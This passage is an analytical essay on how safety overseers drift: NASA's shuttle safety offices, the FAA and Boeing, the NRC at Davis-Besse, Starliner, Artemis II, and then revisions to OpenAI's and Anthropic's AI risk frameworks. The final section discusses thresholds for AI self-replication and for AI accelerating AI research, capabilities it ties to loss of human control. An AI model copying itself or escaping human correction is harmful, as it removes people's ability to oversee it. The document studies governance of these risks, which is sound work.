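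After four test flights, NASA declared the shuttle operational. Several safety offices then lost staff or were reorganized, apparently because managers expected routine flights to need less checking. At Marshall, the safety workforce shrank while the number of flights rose.

NASA also gave its overseers less information. Until 1983, the project offices had to report problems and trends in flight-critical hardware to the shuttle programme manager's level. That year, the agency limited the requirement to problems with hardware that projects shared or with the physical connections between their hardware. Marshall sent its monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 to a long list of people, but the only recipient at Johnson was a flight control engineer. A contractor for Johnson's safety office received statistics on the problems but no descriptions of them.

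Martin Raines, Johnson's director of safety, had submitted the change. He explained in 1986 that he meant to streamline the system, because the old requirements were not productive once the shuttle was operational. The Commission struggled to understand why a safety director would do this. His explanation suggests that he had accepted the programme's view of the shuttle as a routine vehicle, and so gave up information that his office needed.

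Marshall's safety office had the records of O-ring damage, but nobody there had put them together properly. Wiley Bunn, who ran the office, told the Commission that if his staff had done so, "the data just jumps off the page at you". Vaughan stresses that NASA's internal safety organization could not run its own tests to challenge the engineers, but this job needed little more than a list of flights. Structural secrecy doesn't explain that failure well. A shortage of staff may explain some of it, and so may the general belief that the joint was safe.

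### The panels that watched from outside

NASA once had a panel devoted to the safety of shuttle crews. It met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, bringing together engineers, project managers and astronauts to discuss hazards such as aborted missions. NASA expected to need the panel only while the shuttle was being developed and tested. When the panel's chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it with another group, which did not take on its members or its work. The Presidential Commission found that after that, the shuttle programme had no focal point for flight safety.

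The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was more independent. Congress created it after the 1967 Apollo fire killed three astronauts, and allowed no more than four of its nine members to come from NASA. It could give NASA's head unwelcome advice without risking its members' careers at the agency. However, its staff were NASA employees, and its legal duty was to review the studies and plans that NASA referred to it.

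The panel also had far too much to cover. By 1974 it had decided to examine programme management in general, not just safety. It later looked at the shuttle's tyres, brakes, landing gear and spare parts, and even the booster's nozzle. The Commission found no sign that the panel had examined the design of the booster joint or the damage to the O-rings.

Vaughan points out that the panel inspected NASA infrequently and was unlikely to hear about a problem that NASA's own engineers didn't consider serious. The Commission was fairly forgiving of the panel, because it thought no panel with such a broad remit could find every problem.

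### Safety for sale before Columbia

Seventeen years after Challenger, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) expected to find a vigorous safety organization at NASA. NASA had created a new safety office at headquarters but had not given it the direct authority over all safety work that the Presidential Commission had recommended. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

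When Columbia flew, programmes still "bought" safety work from the centres, and their budgets limited how much they could buy. The shuttle programme manager had a safety staff of one. Safety experts could hardly challenge the programmes that paid for their jobs.

One official at Johnson held four safety roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. He advised the programme manager on safety and also ran the review that briefed headquarters on safety before each launch, so headquarters was in effect asking him to assess his own work independently. The Board called his position "a single point of failure", an engineering term for a part with no backup.

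The safety staff's records were also poor. NASA entered foam strikes in its main problem database only if managers had classified them as In-Flight Anomalies. When managers decided not to classify the foam loss of October 2002 that way, they avoided a deadline and also kept the loss out of the database that a safety analyst would have used to look for a trend.

Another list tracked 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than 36 percent of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. With so many waivers, an overseer could hardly treat one as a sign that an item needed special attention.

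During Columbia's last flight, information got lost in the way Vaughan describes. The engineers who analysed the foam strike gave a lower-level group a 40-minute briefing, already shortened to fit the schedule. The Mission Management Team spent three minutes on it. One slide's title suggested that the test data were conservative, meaning that the engineers' program probably overestimated the damage. The slide mentioned only at the bottom that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the test pieces. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, thought the title should have said the models were irrelevant.

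The Board wrote that safety staff had to choose between approving the programme's analysis without scrutiny and trying to win an argument in committee against people who almost always knew more. It thought a strong safety organization would have had the authority to test the wing's carbon panels, as the Board did after the accident.

An overseer's own analysis is only useful if it starts from different assumptions. The headquarters safety office did its own analysis for the 99 percent estimate it presented in October 2002, but the estimate was as optimistic as the tank project's case and supported the launch.

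The advisory panel did little better. In November 1996, as NASA handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor, the panel concluded that streamlining the programme had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, a NASA-appointed team found that the programme was using past success to justify taking more risk. The panel may have been right in 1996, since the effects of the change took years to appear, but nobody should have treated its approval as lasting.

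The Board contrasted NASA with the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force. The corporation has its own laboratories and engineers, so it can find out for itself whether a contractor is right. It follows each rocket from design to launch and must confirm in writing that it has independently verified that the rocket is ready. The Board gives a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches with these checks and 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The checks probably don't explain the whole gap, because the rockets may have differed in other ways, such as their age and design.

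### Boeing employees who checked for the regulator

NASA both flew the shuttle and ran most of the checks on it. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is one test of whether an outside regulator with legal powers would do better. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a false reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

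The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every detail of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays them, which creates a conflict of interest. AI developers who test their own models have a similar conflict, usually without a formal duty to represent a regulator. Delegation does have advantages, because a manufacturer's engineers know the design best. The FAA had also relied on delegation for decades while fatal airline accidents became very rare.

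In its 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. Boeing paid these employees' salaries, although it did not fund the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they felt undue pressure.

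Information also got lost inside the FAA, much as Vaughan describes in her account of structural secrecy. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, while key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

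Other parts of the case do not fit her term, because people at Boeing concealed information from the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud the following year. Better communication would not have been enough if people at Boeing did not want the FAA to know.

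After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had already told airlines to remind pilots how to handle the fault, and despite this estimate it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It had accepted Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond in time. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

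### Who had to prove what at Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of certain American reactors about cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor's lid, after engineers had found dangerous ones at another plant. It wanted the plants most at risk to inspect their tubes by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which operated the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it shut down the reactor for refuelling at the end of March.

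Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, but the agency never issued it and instead agreed to let the plant run until 16 February 2002. That March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole more than six inches deep in the reactor vessel's steel lid. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure coolant.

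The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had let the plant run largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy. He also found that the NRC seemed to have informally adopted an "unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would close a plant. Officially, the agency could close a plant if it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the criticism.

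The burden of proof had shifted at Davis-Besse much as it did at NASA. The NRC's staff could prove that the tubes were cracked only through an inspection, which FirstEnergy wanted to postpone. Columbia's engineers faced the same problem when managers asked them to justify taking pictures of the wing. Unlike those engineers, the NRC had the legal power to order the inspection, but it chose a compromise.

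The NRC's reliance on the plant's operator for information also contributed. In September 2002 the NRC's lessons-learned task force concluded that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience at other reactors, and that the NRC had not put together the information it had. That information included the fact that filters inside the plant had been clogging with rust. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that its employees had made false statements to the NRC, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The NRC's staff had therefore judged the risk partly from false evidence, though they were still worried enough to draft the order.

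### Drift or capture

Regulatory capture is an older and simpler explanation for lenient regulators. A captured regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, for instance because companies lobby it, offer its staff jobs or have powerful friends in the legislature. Capture adds more to the explanation in some cases than in others.

| Overseer | Dependence for information | Dependence for resources | Shared view of what was normal |
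|---|---|---|---|
| NASA safety offices before Challenger | Strong, but Marshall's office had the O-ring records | Strong | Strong, as in the 1983 cut in reporting |
| NASA safety offices before Columbia | Strong | Strong, since programmes bought their services | Strong, as in the 99 percent estimate |
| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | Strong | Some, since NASA supplied its staff | Little evidence |
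| FAA and the 737 MAX | Strong, and Boeing withheld facts | Strong for Boeing's authorised employees, weak for the FAA itself | Strong on how pilots would react |
| NRC and Davis-Besse | Some, and FirstEnergy gave false information | Little evidence | Some, on how much proof a shutdown required |

Overseers' decisions after they had the facts help distinguish these explanations. If ignorance was the problem, new information should have changed those decisions, but it did not at NASA headquarters in August 1985, at the FAA in December 2018 or at the NRC in late 2001. Dependence on others for information therefore cannot fully explain any of the three cases, and either capture or a shared view of what was normal must explain the rest.

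Regulatory capture explains Davis-Besse at least as well as normalization of deviance does. If the inspector general was right, the NRC knowingly took a risk, largely to save a company money. Capture also explains some of what happened at the FAA. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's engineers at Boeing's request on other safety questions, including the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables. Those engineers had not come to see the problem as normal and had told their managers so.

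Regulatory capture is a less useful explanation for NASA, where most of the overseers belonged to the agency they were overseeing. Safety staff paid out of a programme's budget can become as compliant as regulators who have been lobbied. But capture does not explain why Bunn's office failed to put together records it already had, or why the FAA's flight-test staff knew about a change that its certification engineers did not.

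Structural explanations can also excuse people too easily. When Vaughan sent a draft of her book to the people she had interviewed, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol complained, "You make us sound like puppets." He was speaking for the engineers, but his complaint applies to their overseers too. In July 1985 Moore depended on Marshall for his facts, but he could still have asked how many joints had already undergone the 200-pound check and what had happened to them.

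## What NASA changed and whether it held

After each shuttle accident, investigators told NASA to repair the hardware and to give its overseers more independence. The repairs lasted better than the independence did. NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, and O-rings never destroyed another shuttle. But by Columbia's last mission, most of the independence that the Presidential Commission had asked for had either never been established or been lost.

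We can judge these reforms better by looking at how people responded to the next ambiguous warning, given what they knew at the time, than by counting accidents. Whether a launch ends safely depends on luck as well as care.

### A safety office without authority

The Presidential Commission wanted a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to NASA's administrator. It wanted the office to have "direct authority" over safety work throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it checked.

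James Fletcher, NASA's administrator, set up a safety office in July 1986, and it soon began studying in-flight anomalies, overtime and shortages of spare parts. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the head of the office could set policy, advise and coordinate, but was not in charge of the safety work itself. In 1990 the General Accounting Office called for NASA to fund the field centres' safety offices centrally. It said most of NASA's safety managers thought this would make those offices independent. NASA had still not made the change by 2003.

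The new office did not take control of waivers either. In 1988 the committee auditing the shuttle's hazard reviews found that NASA had few consistent criteria for granting waivers. The written justifications seemed "biased toward proving that the design is 'safe'", and the committee could find no independent analysis of those justifications.

In the 1990s NASA also gave up much of its ability to check work on the shuttle. Under a 1996 contract, a single company ran most shuttle operations and oversaw its own production and safety, while NASA kept what it called "insight", meaning reviews and performance figures. NASA cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced people replaced some of them. From 2001 the shuttle programme no longer required Boeing to analyse hazards across the whole vehicle, so Boeing examined each subsystem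 separately. Separate analyses can miss hazards that involve more than one part of the vehicle, such as foam coming off the tank and hitting the wing.

Each of these cuts saved money immediately, and the shuttles kept landing. NASA flew 87 missions in a row without losing a crew between Challenger and Columbia. Anyone who wanted to keep an inspection had to argue against that record without a recent accident to cite. Yet most of those flights took place before the 1996 contract, so they were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe without the inspections.

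In *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* (2006), Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer note that the Challenger investigations and the revived safety programme had led people to expect fewer accidents, or none. But in July 2002, six months before Columbia's last launch, a task force warned that NASA had no truly independent safety organization with the authority to stop critical work. It proposed creating one and giving it one of "three keys" needed to certify a launch. NASA and its contractor would hold the other two.

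### An independent technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the basic mistake was to let the shuttle programme control the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the waivers all at once. A manager who is late and over budget has an obvious reason to waive a requirement. The Board therefore proposed a separate technical authority, which would:

- maintain the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them;
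- decide what counted as an anomaly;
- own the hazard reports, and analyse trends and hazards across the whole vehicle;
- verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch.

NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office direct command of the shuttle's safety staff. The Presidential Commission had made a similar recommendation 17 years earlier.

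Under this plan, the technical authority, rather than the shuttle programme's managers, would have decided in October 2002 whether the loss of foam from the tank was merely an "action". The authority would have had no launch date to protect. It might still have made the same decision, because NASA's engineers had been treating foam as a maintenance matter for a decade, and a separate budget does not change how people see a familiar problem.

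### What the Navy did differently

The Board based much of this proposal on two US Navy programmes. The Navy began the first, SUBSAFE, two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. It is meant to prevent flooding and to help a submarine recover if it floods. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could go until it had recertified the vessel. A programme manager who wants to adjust a SUBSAFE requirement needs approval from both the organization that owns the technical requirements and the one that verifies compliance.

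The second programme, Naval Reactors, is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion from design to disposal. By 2003 it had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The same calculation that showed 24 shuttle flights to be weak evidence gives a much stronger result here, an upper bound on the accident rate of about one in 1,800 reactor-years.

Several of Naval Reactors' practices seem well suited to preventing drift. Its director serves for at least eight years. The programme records the reason for every technical requirement, so an engineer who wants to relax one can find out what it was for. If nobody at a meeting disagrees, the managers have to examine the proposal critically themselves. Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the Challenger accident since 1996, whereas the Board found that NASA had not used any of its own accidents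 to train new engineers or future managers.

The comparison has weaknesses. The Board chose these programmes because they had succeeded, and other organizations may have had the same rules and still had accidents. The Navy also runs many similar vessels for decades, while NASA had a handful of experimental ones and often did not know how strong their parts were. Even a strict programme does not protect vessels that have not yet gone through it, and the Navy lost another submarine, Scorpion, in 1968, before it had full SUBSAFE certification.

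### What NASA kept from the 2003 reforms

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted changes to NASA's organization because it expected that the energy NASA put into safety after the accident would "inevitably dissipate over time". Those changes would take years, so NASA only had to prepare a detailed plan for them before the next flight. It was then supposed to report to Congress every year. The Board left enforcement to Congress and the White House because NASA answers only to them.

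In 2003 NASA set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center at its Langley centre in Virginia. It has its own budget and specialists, and it can run tests for a programme or look into a concern that an individual engineer raises. This let NASA's overseers check claims themselves, which they could not do before either accident. But the centre only makes recommendations and cannot stop a launch.

At the start of 2005 NASA placed the technical authority under the chief engineer, who made individual specialists responsible for particular standards. Within about a year the new administrator, Michael Griffin, had moved most of this authority to engineers at the field centres, who could appeal to the chief engineer and finally to Griffin. NASA still uses a version of this system, and programmes need the technical authorities' agreement before accepting significant safety risks. It is weaker than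 the system the Board proposed, because the field centres rely on the programmes for much of their work.

### The next pieces of foam

A task group led by two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, checked whether NASA had carried out the 15 recommendations the Board wanted completed before the shuttle flew again. In the summer of 2005 it concluded that NASA had fully met 12. The other three, which were the most directly relevant to Columbia, were to stop the tank from shedding debris, make the orbiter tougher, and develop the ability to repair it in orbit. The group did not treat this as a reason to keep the shuttle grounded, and NASA launched Discovery on STS-114 on 26 July.

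Seven members of the group added a dissent to its final report. They thought NASA's leaders had not been rigorous enough and had let unrealistic launch dates shape the work. If they were right, the schedule pressure that the Board had criticised was already affecting the effort to correct it.

About two minutes after launch, a piece of foam weighing nearly a pound came off Discovery's tank. It was roughly half as heavy as the piece that had fatally damaged Columbia, and it missed the orbiter. NASA had replaced the bipod ramp that shed the Columbia foam, but this piece came from a different ramp, which engineers had considered removing and decided to keep.

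The flight therefore showed that one reform had failed and others had worked. NASA still could not stop large pieces of foam from coming off the tank. But new cameras recorded the foam coming off, the crew inspected the heat shield with a sensor on a long boom, and managers grounded the fleet within a day or so even though the foam had hit nothing. After foam came off during STS-112 in 2002, they had flown the next mission as planned. Both pieces of foam missed the orbiter, so the difference in response came from how people interpreted the near miss.

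NASA removed the ramp before the next flight, STS-121. That left dozens of smaller foam wedges called ice-frost ramps, which also sometimes lost foam. NASA rated the hazard from them as probable over the life of the programme and potentially catastrophic. At the Flight Readiness Review in June 2006, Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety who had questioned the foam rationale in October 2002, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, said that NASA should not launch until it had redesigned these ramps.

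Griffin overruled them. He argued that if foam damaged the orbiter, the crew could shelter in the space station until another shuttle came for them, so NASA was mainly risking the vehicle and the programme. He also argued that waiting would crowd the remaining flights together before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010, which could create worse schedule pressure. O'Connor and Scolese recorded their objections on the launch certificate but did not appeal, because they accepted that the crew had a refuge. Discovery launched on 4 July, lost only small amounts of foam and landed safely.

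### An objection on the record

The procedure succeeded in informing the person in charge. In 1986 nobody told the official chairing the final review that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch. In 2006 the objectors told the administrator themselves, and he gave his reasons and took responsibility for the decision in public.

The chief engineer's refusal could not stop the launch, because under NASA's arrangement it was only advice. The Board had wanted an independent body to verify that each shuttle was ready, and under that arrangement the refusal might have kept Discovery on the ground. An overruled objection on a certificate looks a lot like a waiver, since it records that somebody accepted a risk without reducing it.

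Its value depends on whether the decision-maker has to answer the actual objection. Griffin answered it, though not completely. The rescue shuttle would have used a tank with the same ice-frost ramps, so the backup plan was exposed to the same hazard that made it necessary. But he relied on a specific plan that others could examine, whereas managers in 1986 and 2002 had relied mostly on the fact that earlier flights had returned safely.

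Discovery's safe landing does not settle who was right. Even if the ramps had a 1 in 50 chance of causing serious damage, the shuttle would have returned unharmed 98 percent of the time. NASA later redesigned the ramps, which suggests that the objection had some effect. Recorded objections would stop being useful if administrators routinely overruled them and objectors came to expect it.

### Starliner

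Boeing's Starliner tested whether these habits could survive with a different vehicle and kind of contract. In 2014 NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to build capsules to take astronauts to the space station. It wanted two so that one would remain if the other was grounded. The history below comes mainly from *Boeing insists NASA criticism will reinforce efforts on Starliner* (2026), with details of the crewed flight from SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026).

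| Attempt | What went wrong | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019, no crew | A timing error caused excessive thruster firing, and ten thrusters failed | NASA called it a "high-visibility close call" |
| August 2021, no crew | 13 of 24 oxidizer valves stuck shut before launch | Boeing swapped the service module |
| May 2022, no crew | Three thrusters failed in flight | NASA prepared to fly a crew |
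| June 2024, two astronauts | Five thrusters failed near the station, and seven of eight helium manifolds leaked | Controllers recovered four thrusters and the capsule docked |

The astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, had expected to be away for little more than a week. They stayed in orbit for 286 days and came home in a SpaceX capsule.

In February 2026 NASA released the report of an independent investigation into Starliner's crewed flight. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), tests had shown even before the 2019 flight that Starliner's thrusters could get hotter than their qualification allowed. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that inquiries into the earlier flights had often stopped before finding the direct cause, or had accepted a problem as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA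 had treated the shuttle's O-rings in much the same way.

The contract made the problem harder to catch. NASA had chosen to supervise Boeing lightly, and *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Isaacman said this left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify the capsule. NASA required the engines that bring Starliner out of orbit to keep working after any two faults. The design had failed to meet this requirement since early in development, but SpaceQ reports that nobody identified the flaw until shortly before the crewed launch, so a technical authority could not have refused a waiver for it any earlier.

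People also stopped objecting. The investigators interviewed 66 people, and some felt that NASA's engineers had to show Starliner was unsafe when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One person quoted in Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) said, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." Over five years, the programme spent 41 months, about two-thirds of the time, within six months of a planned launch date. The investigators blamed this for stress and fatigue among staff.

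NASA was slow to classify what had happened, too. *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* (Wattles, 2026) reports that NASA at first let the programme that managed Starliner investigate itself. It took 20 months to declare the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category. That category also covers any accident that costs more than $2 million, and Isaacman said he was not comparing Starliner with the shuttle disasters. But the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought an earlier declaration would have made it much clearer who should decide how to bring the crew home. In 2003 the Board had wanted to take this sort of classification away from the programmes for much the same reason.

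The investigation has limits as evidence. The interviewees were recalling a bitter dispute after learning how the flight had gone. Isaacman took office in December 2025, so he was mostly criticising his predecessors, and he had flown twice on the SpaceX capsule that competes with Starliner. However, the investigators finished their report in November, before he arrived.

NASA also made two sound decisions during the flight. The first was to dock, which the investigators praised because backing away or heading straight home could have made the thruster problems worse. They judged the decision against its alternatives, which is a better test than the result. The second was to send Starliner home without a crew in September 2024. The capsule landed safely, but another thruster failed on the way down, leaving only one to control movement in that direction. The investigators concluded that losing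 that one too would have killed a crew.

NASA now says it will not put astronauts on Starliner until it understands and corrects the technical causes. CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* (2026) reports that the next flight will carry no crew, and Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that astronauts will not fly on it until 2028. In February, NASA officials were still discussing a crewed flight by the end of 2026. So far, the agency has delayed the crewed flight rather than relax its standard. But the pressure behind the original decisions remains. NASA acknowledged that it had let the goal of having two providers influence engineering decisions, and Isaacman still defends that goal.

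### The Artemis II heat shield

While NASA was dealing with Starliner, it also had to decide whether to send four astronauts around the Moon in Orion, the capsule for its Artemis missions, whose heat shield had not worked as intended. The shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material meant to char and wear away gradually. When Orion returned from its first trip to the Moon, without a crew, in 2022, the Avcoat had cracked and pieces of charred material had broken off.

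NASA reproduced the damage in ground tests. Engineers found that Orion's path, which dipped into the atmosphere, rose and then came down again, had let gas build up inside the Avcoat until it cracked. NASA kept the same type of shield for Artemis II but shortened the distance the capsule could travel after entering the atmosphere, so that the shield would spend less time at the temperatures that caused the damage.

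Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield engineer, called this "playing Russian roulette" with the crew's lives, quoted in Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*. Camarda flew on STS-114, which lost foam two and a half years after Columbia.

Artemis II returned safely in April 2026. That alone does not answer Camarda, since a single flight can be unacceptably risky and still be likely to succeed. The inspections are more informative because NASA found nine places where charred material had come off the main part of the shield, compared with 103 on the first flight. Engineers had identified a cause, said in advance what would reduce the damage, and then measured a large reduction. NASA never had evidence this good for the foam or the O-rings before it accepted the risks they posed.

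So far, only one flight has used the new path. NASA said that the shield's performance matched predictions but didn't say how many spots of damage engineers had predicted, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the test was. In WFTV's *Artemis II data analysis underway as NASA eyes next moon mission* (2026), the space analyst Ken Kremer said that a shield that looked good was "not sufficient" and called for X-rays and other measurements. NASA began X-ray scans in August and is still testing samples.

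Whatever the result, the critics were also right that the crew were aboard for the first full test of Orion's new path home from the Moon. NASA could have flown another mission without astronauts or waited for a better shield, though either would have taken considerable time and money. Whether NASA was right to go ahead depends on how well its tests and models supported the decision before launch, and engineers who had studied the shield disagreed about that.

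NASA changed the Avcoat for Artemis III so that gas can escape more evenly, rather than making nine damaged spots the new standard. It attached the new shield to the capsule in July. But Artemis III, planned for 2027, will stay in low Earth orbit, and a capsule returning from there carries about half as much energy per pound as one returning from the Moon. Unless NASA adds another test flight, the redesigned shield will first be exposed to the heat of a lunar return on Artemis IV, with astronauts aboard.

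## How written limits on AI risk have been revised

NASA flew in breach of its ban on dangerous debris but left the ban unchanged. AI developers, by contrast, write their own limits and can reword them when they choose, usually with a public note explaining why. Outsiders can therefore trace these revisions fairly easily, although the wording alone doesn't show how strictly a company applied its limits.

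Two documents have the longest public records. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and replaced it with a second version in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026.

### The main revisions

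The table is based on the companies' change logs and, for the clauses about competitors, on *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

| Revision | Old criterion | New criterion | Stated reason | Events around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | A model able to replicate and adapt on its own triggers stricter safeguards; full tests every 3 months | The same ability prompts more evaluation; full tests every 6 months | The ability did not warrant the safeguards; frequent tests were rushed | Anthropic's review of its first year found tests finished 3 days late |
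| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Persuasion is a tracked risk; no allowance for competitors | Persuasion dropped; OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a competitor's are weaker | Focus on severe harm; a competitor's release limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve | Four competitors had published frameworks in February, all with some comparison to other models or tools |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | Security need not stop any sophisticated insider | Few employees could steal a model, so the effect on risk is small | Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had activated these protections |
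| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | No training or release without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on competitors | A company that pauses alone could make the world less safe | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic consults its oversight trust on external reviewers | The trust approves the reviewers and can request a review | None given | Two months after version 3.0 |
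| Anthropic 3.1 and 3.4, April and July 2026 | AI could compress two years of past progress into one | Overall progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and looks likely to accelerate further | The earlier wording was ambiguous | Anthropic's models were improving faster |

In the first row, the standard seems to have been loosened to match performance. Anthropic missed a three-month deadline by three days and then doubled the interval. Anthropic (2026) explains that the short interval had led to hurried, lower-quality tests, which is a credible reason to lengthen it. Anthropic also disclosed this lapse and others, including tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The explanation would be easier to accept if Anthropic had shown that the longer interval produced better tests.

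Both companies also softened their treatment of AI systems that can copy themselves, an ability closely tied to loss of human control. Anthropic turned it from a trigger into a checkpoint. OpenAI's 2025 framework put autonomous replication among its "research categories". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes these as covering risks that people don't yet understand or can't yet test well. Both companies had decided that the original thresholds were premature, though neither had reported that self-replication was harmless. They may be right about the thresholds, but they didn't replace them with anything equally firm.

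OpenAI gave a different reason for dropping persuasion, saying the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, because the 2023 version had defined the Critical threshold as a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. With the category gone, OpenAI no longer had to decide whether a model had crossed that threshold.

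### The promise to pause

Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) a "public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

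Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026. It now promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" AI, meaning AI that could dramatically speed up research:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
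- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

If even one leading competitor is careless, neither promise applies. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Missing safeguards were enough to stop a model under the old policy, but now somebody must first produce evidence about other companies. This resembles the shift in the burden of proof before the Challenger launch.

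Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the security it expected to need was more than any single company could achieve, and it cited a report by the research organization RAND that called the highest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards so loosely that complying would be easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. An open retreat is better than that, though it still leaves the public without the old commitment.

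People disagree about how firm the commitment was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the rewrite says that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, including when other developers did not make similar promises. The writer, who had pushed for the change for about a year, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making the commitment seem firmer than that. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the promise as conditional on what competitors did.

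The older versions partly support both of them. According to Williams and colleagues, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions because of another developer only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In 2026, whether Anthropic had promised to stop at all came to depend largely on what its competitors did. Comparing only the last two versions would miss the first of these changes.

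### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI

One threshold kept in the rewrite concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, people may have much less time to notice and correct mistakes. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model crossed this threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

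In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, not researchers' productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before.

In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) excluded another possible reading. The threshold would not be met if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The policy also defines doubling exactly. If a normal year's progress equals a ninefold increase in scale, a year at double the rate equals an 81-fold increase, because it contains two normal years' progress.

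Anthropic made both clarifications as its models were approaching the threshold, and both ruled out interpretations that would have made it easier to cross, as one would expect from drift. But the new wording also let Anthropic count expected acceleration, not just observed acceleration, which later made the threshold easier to cross.

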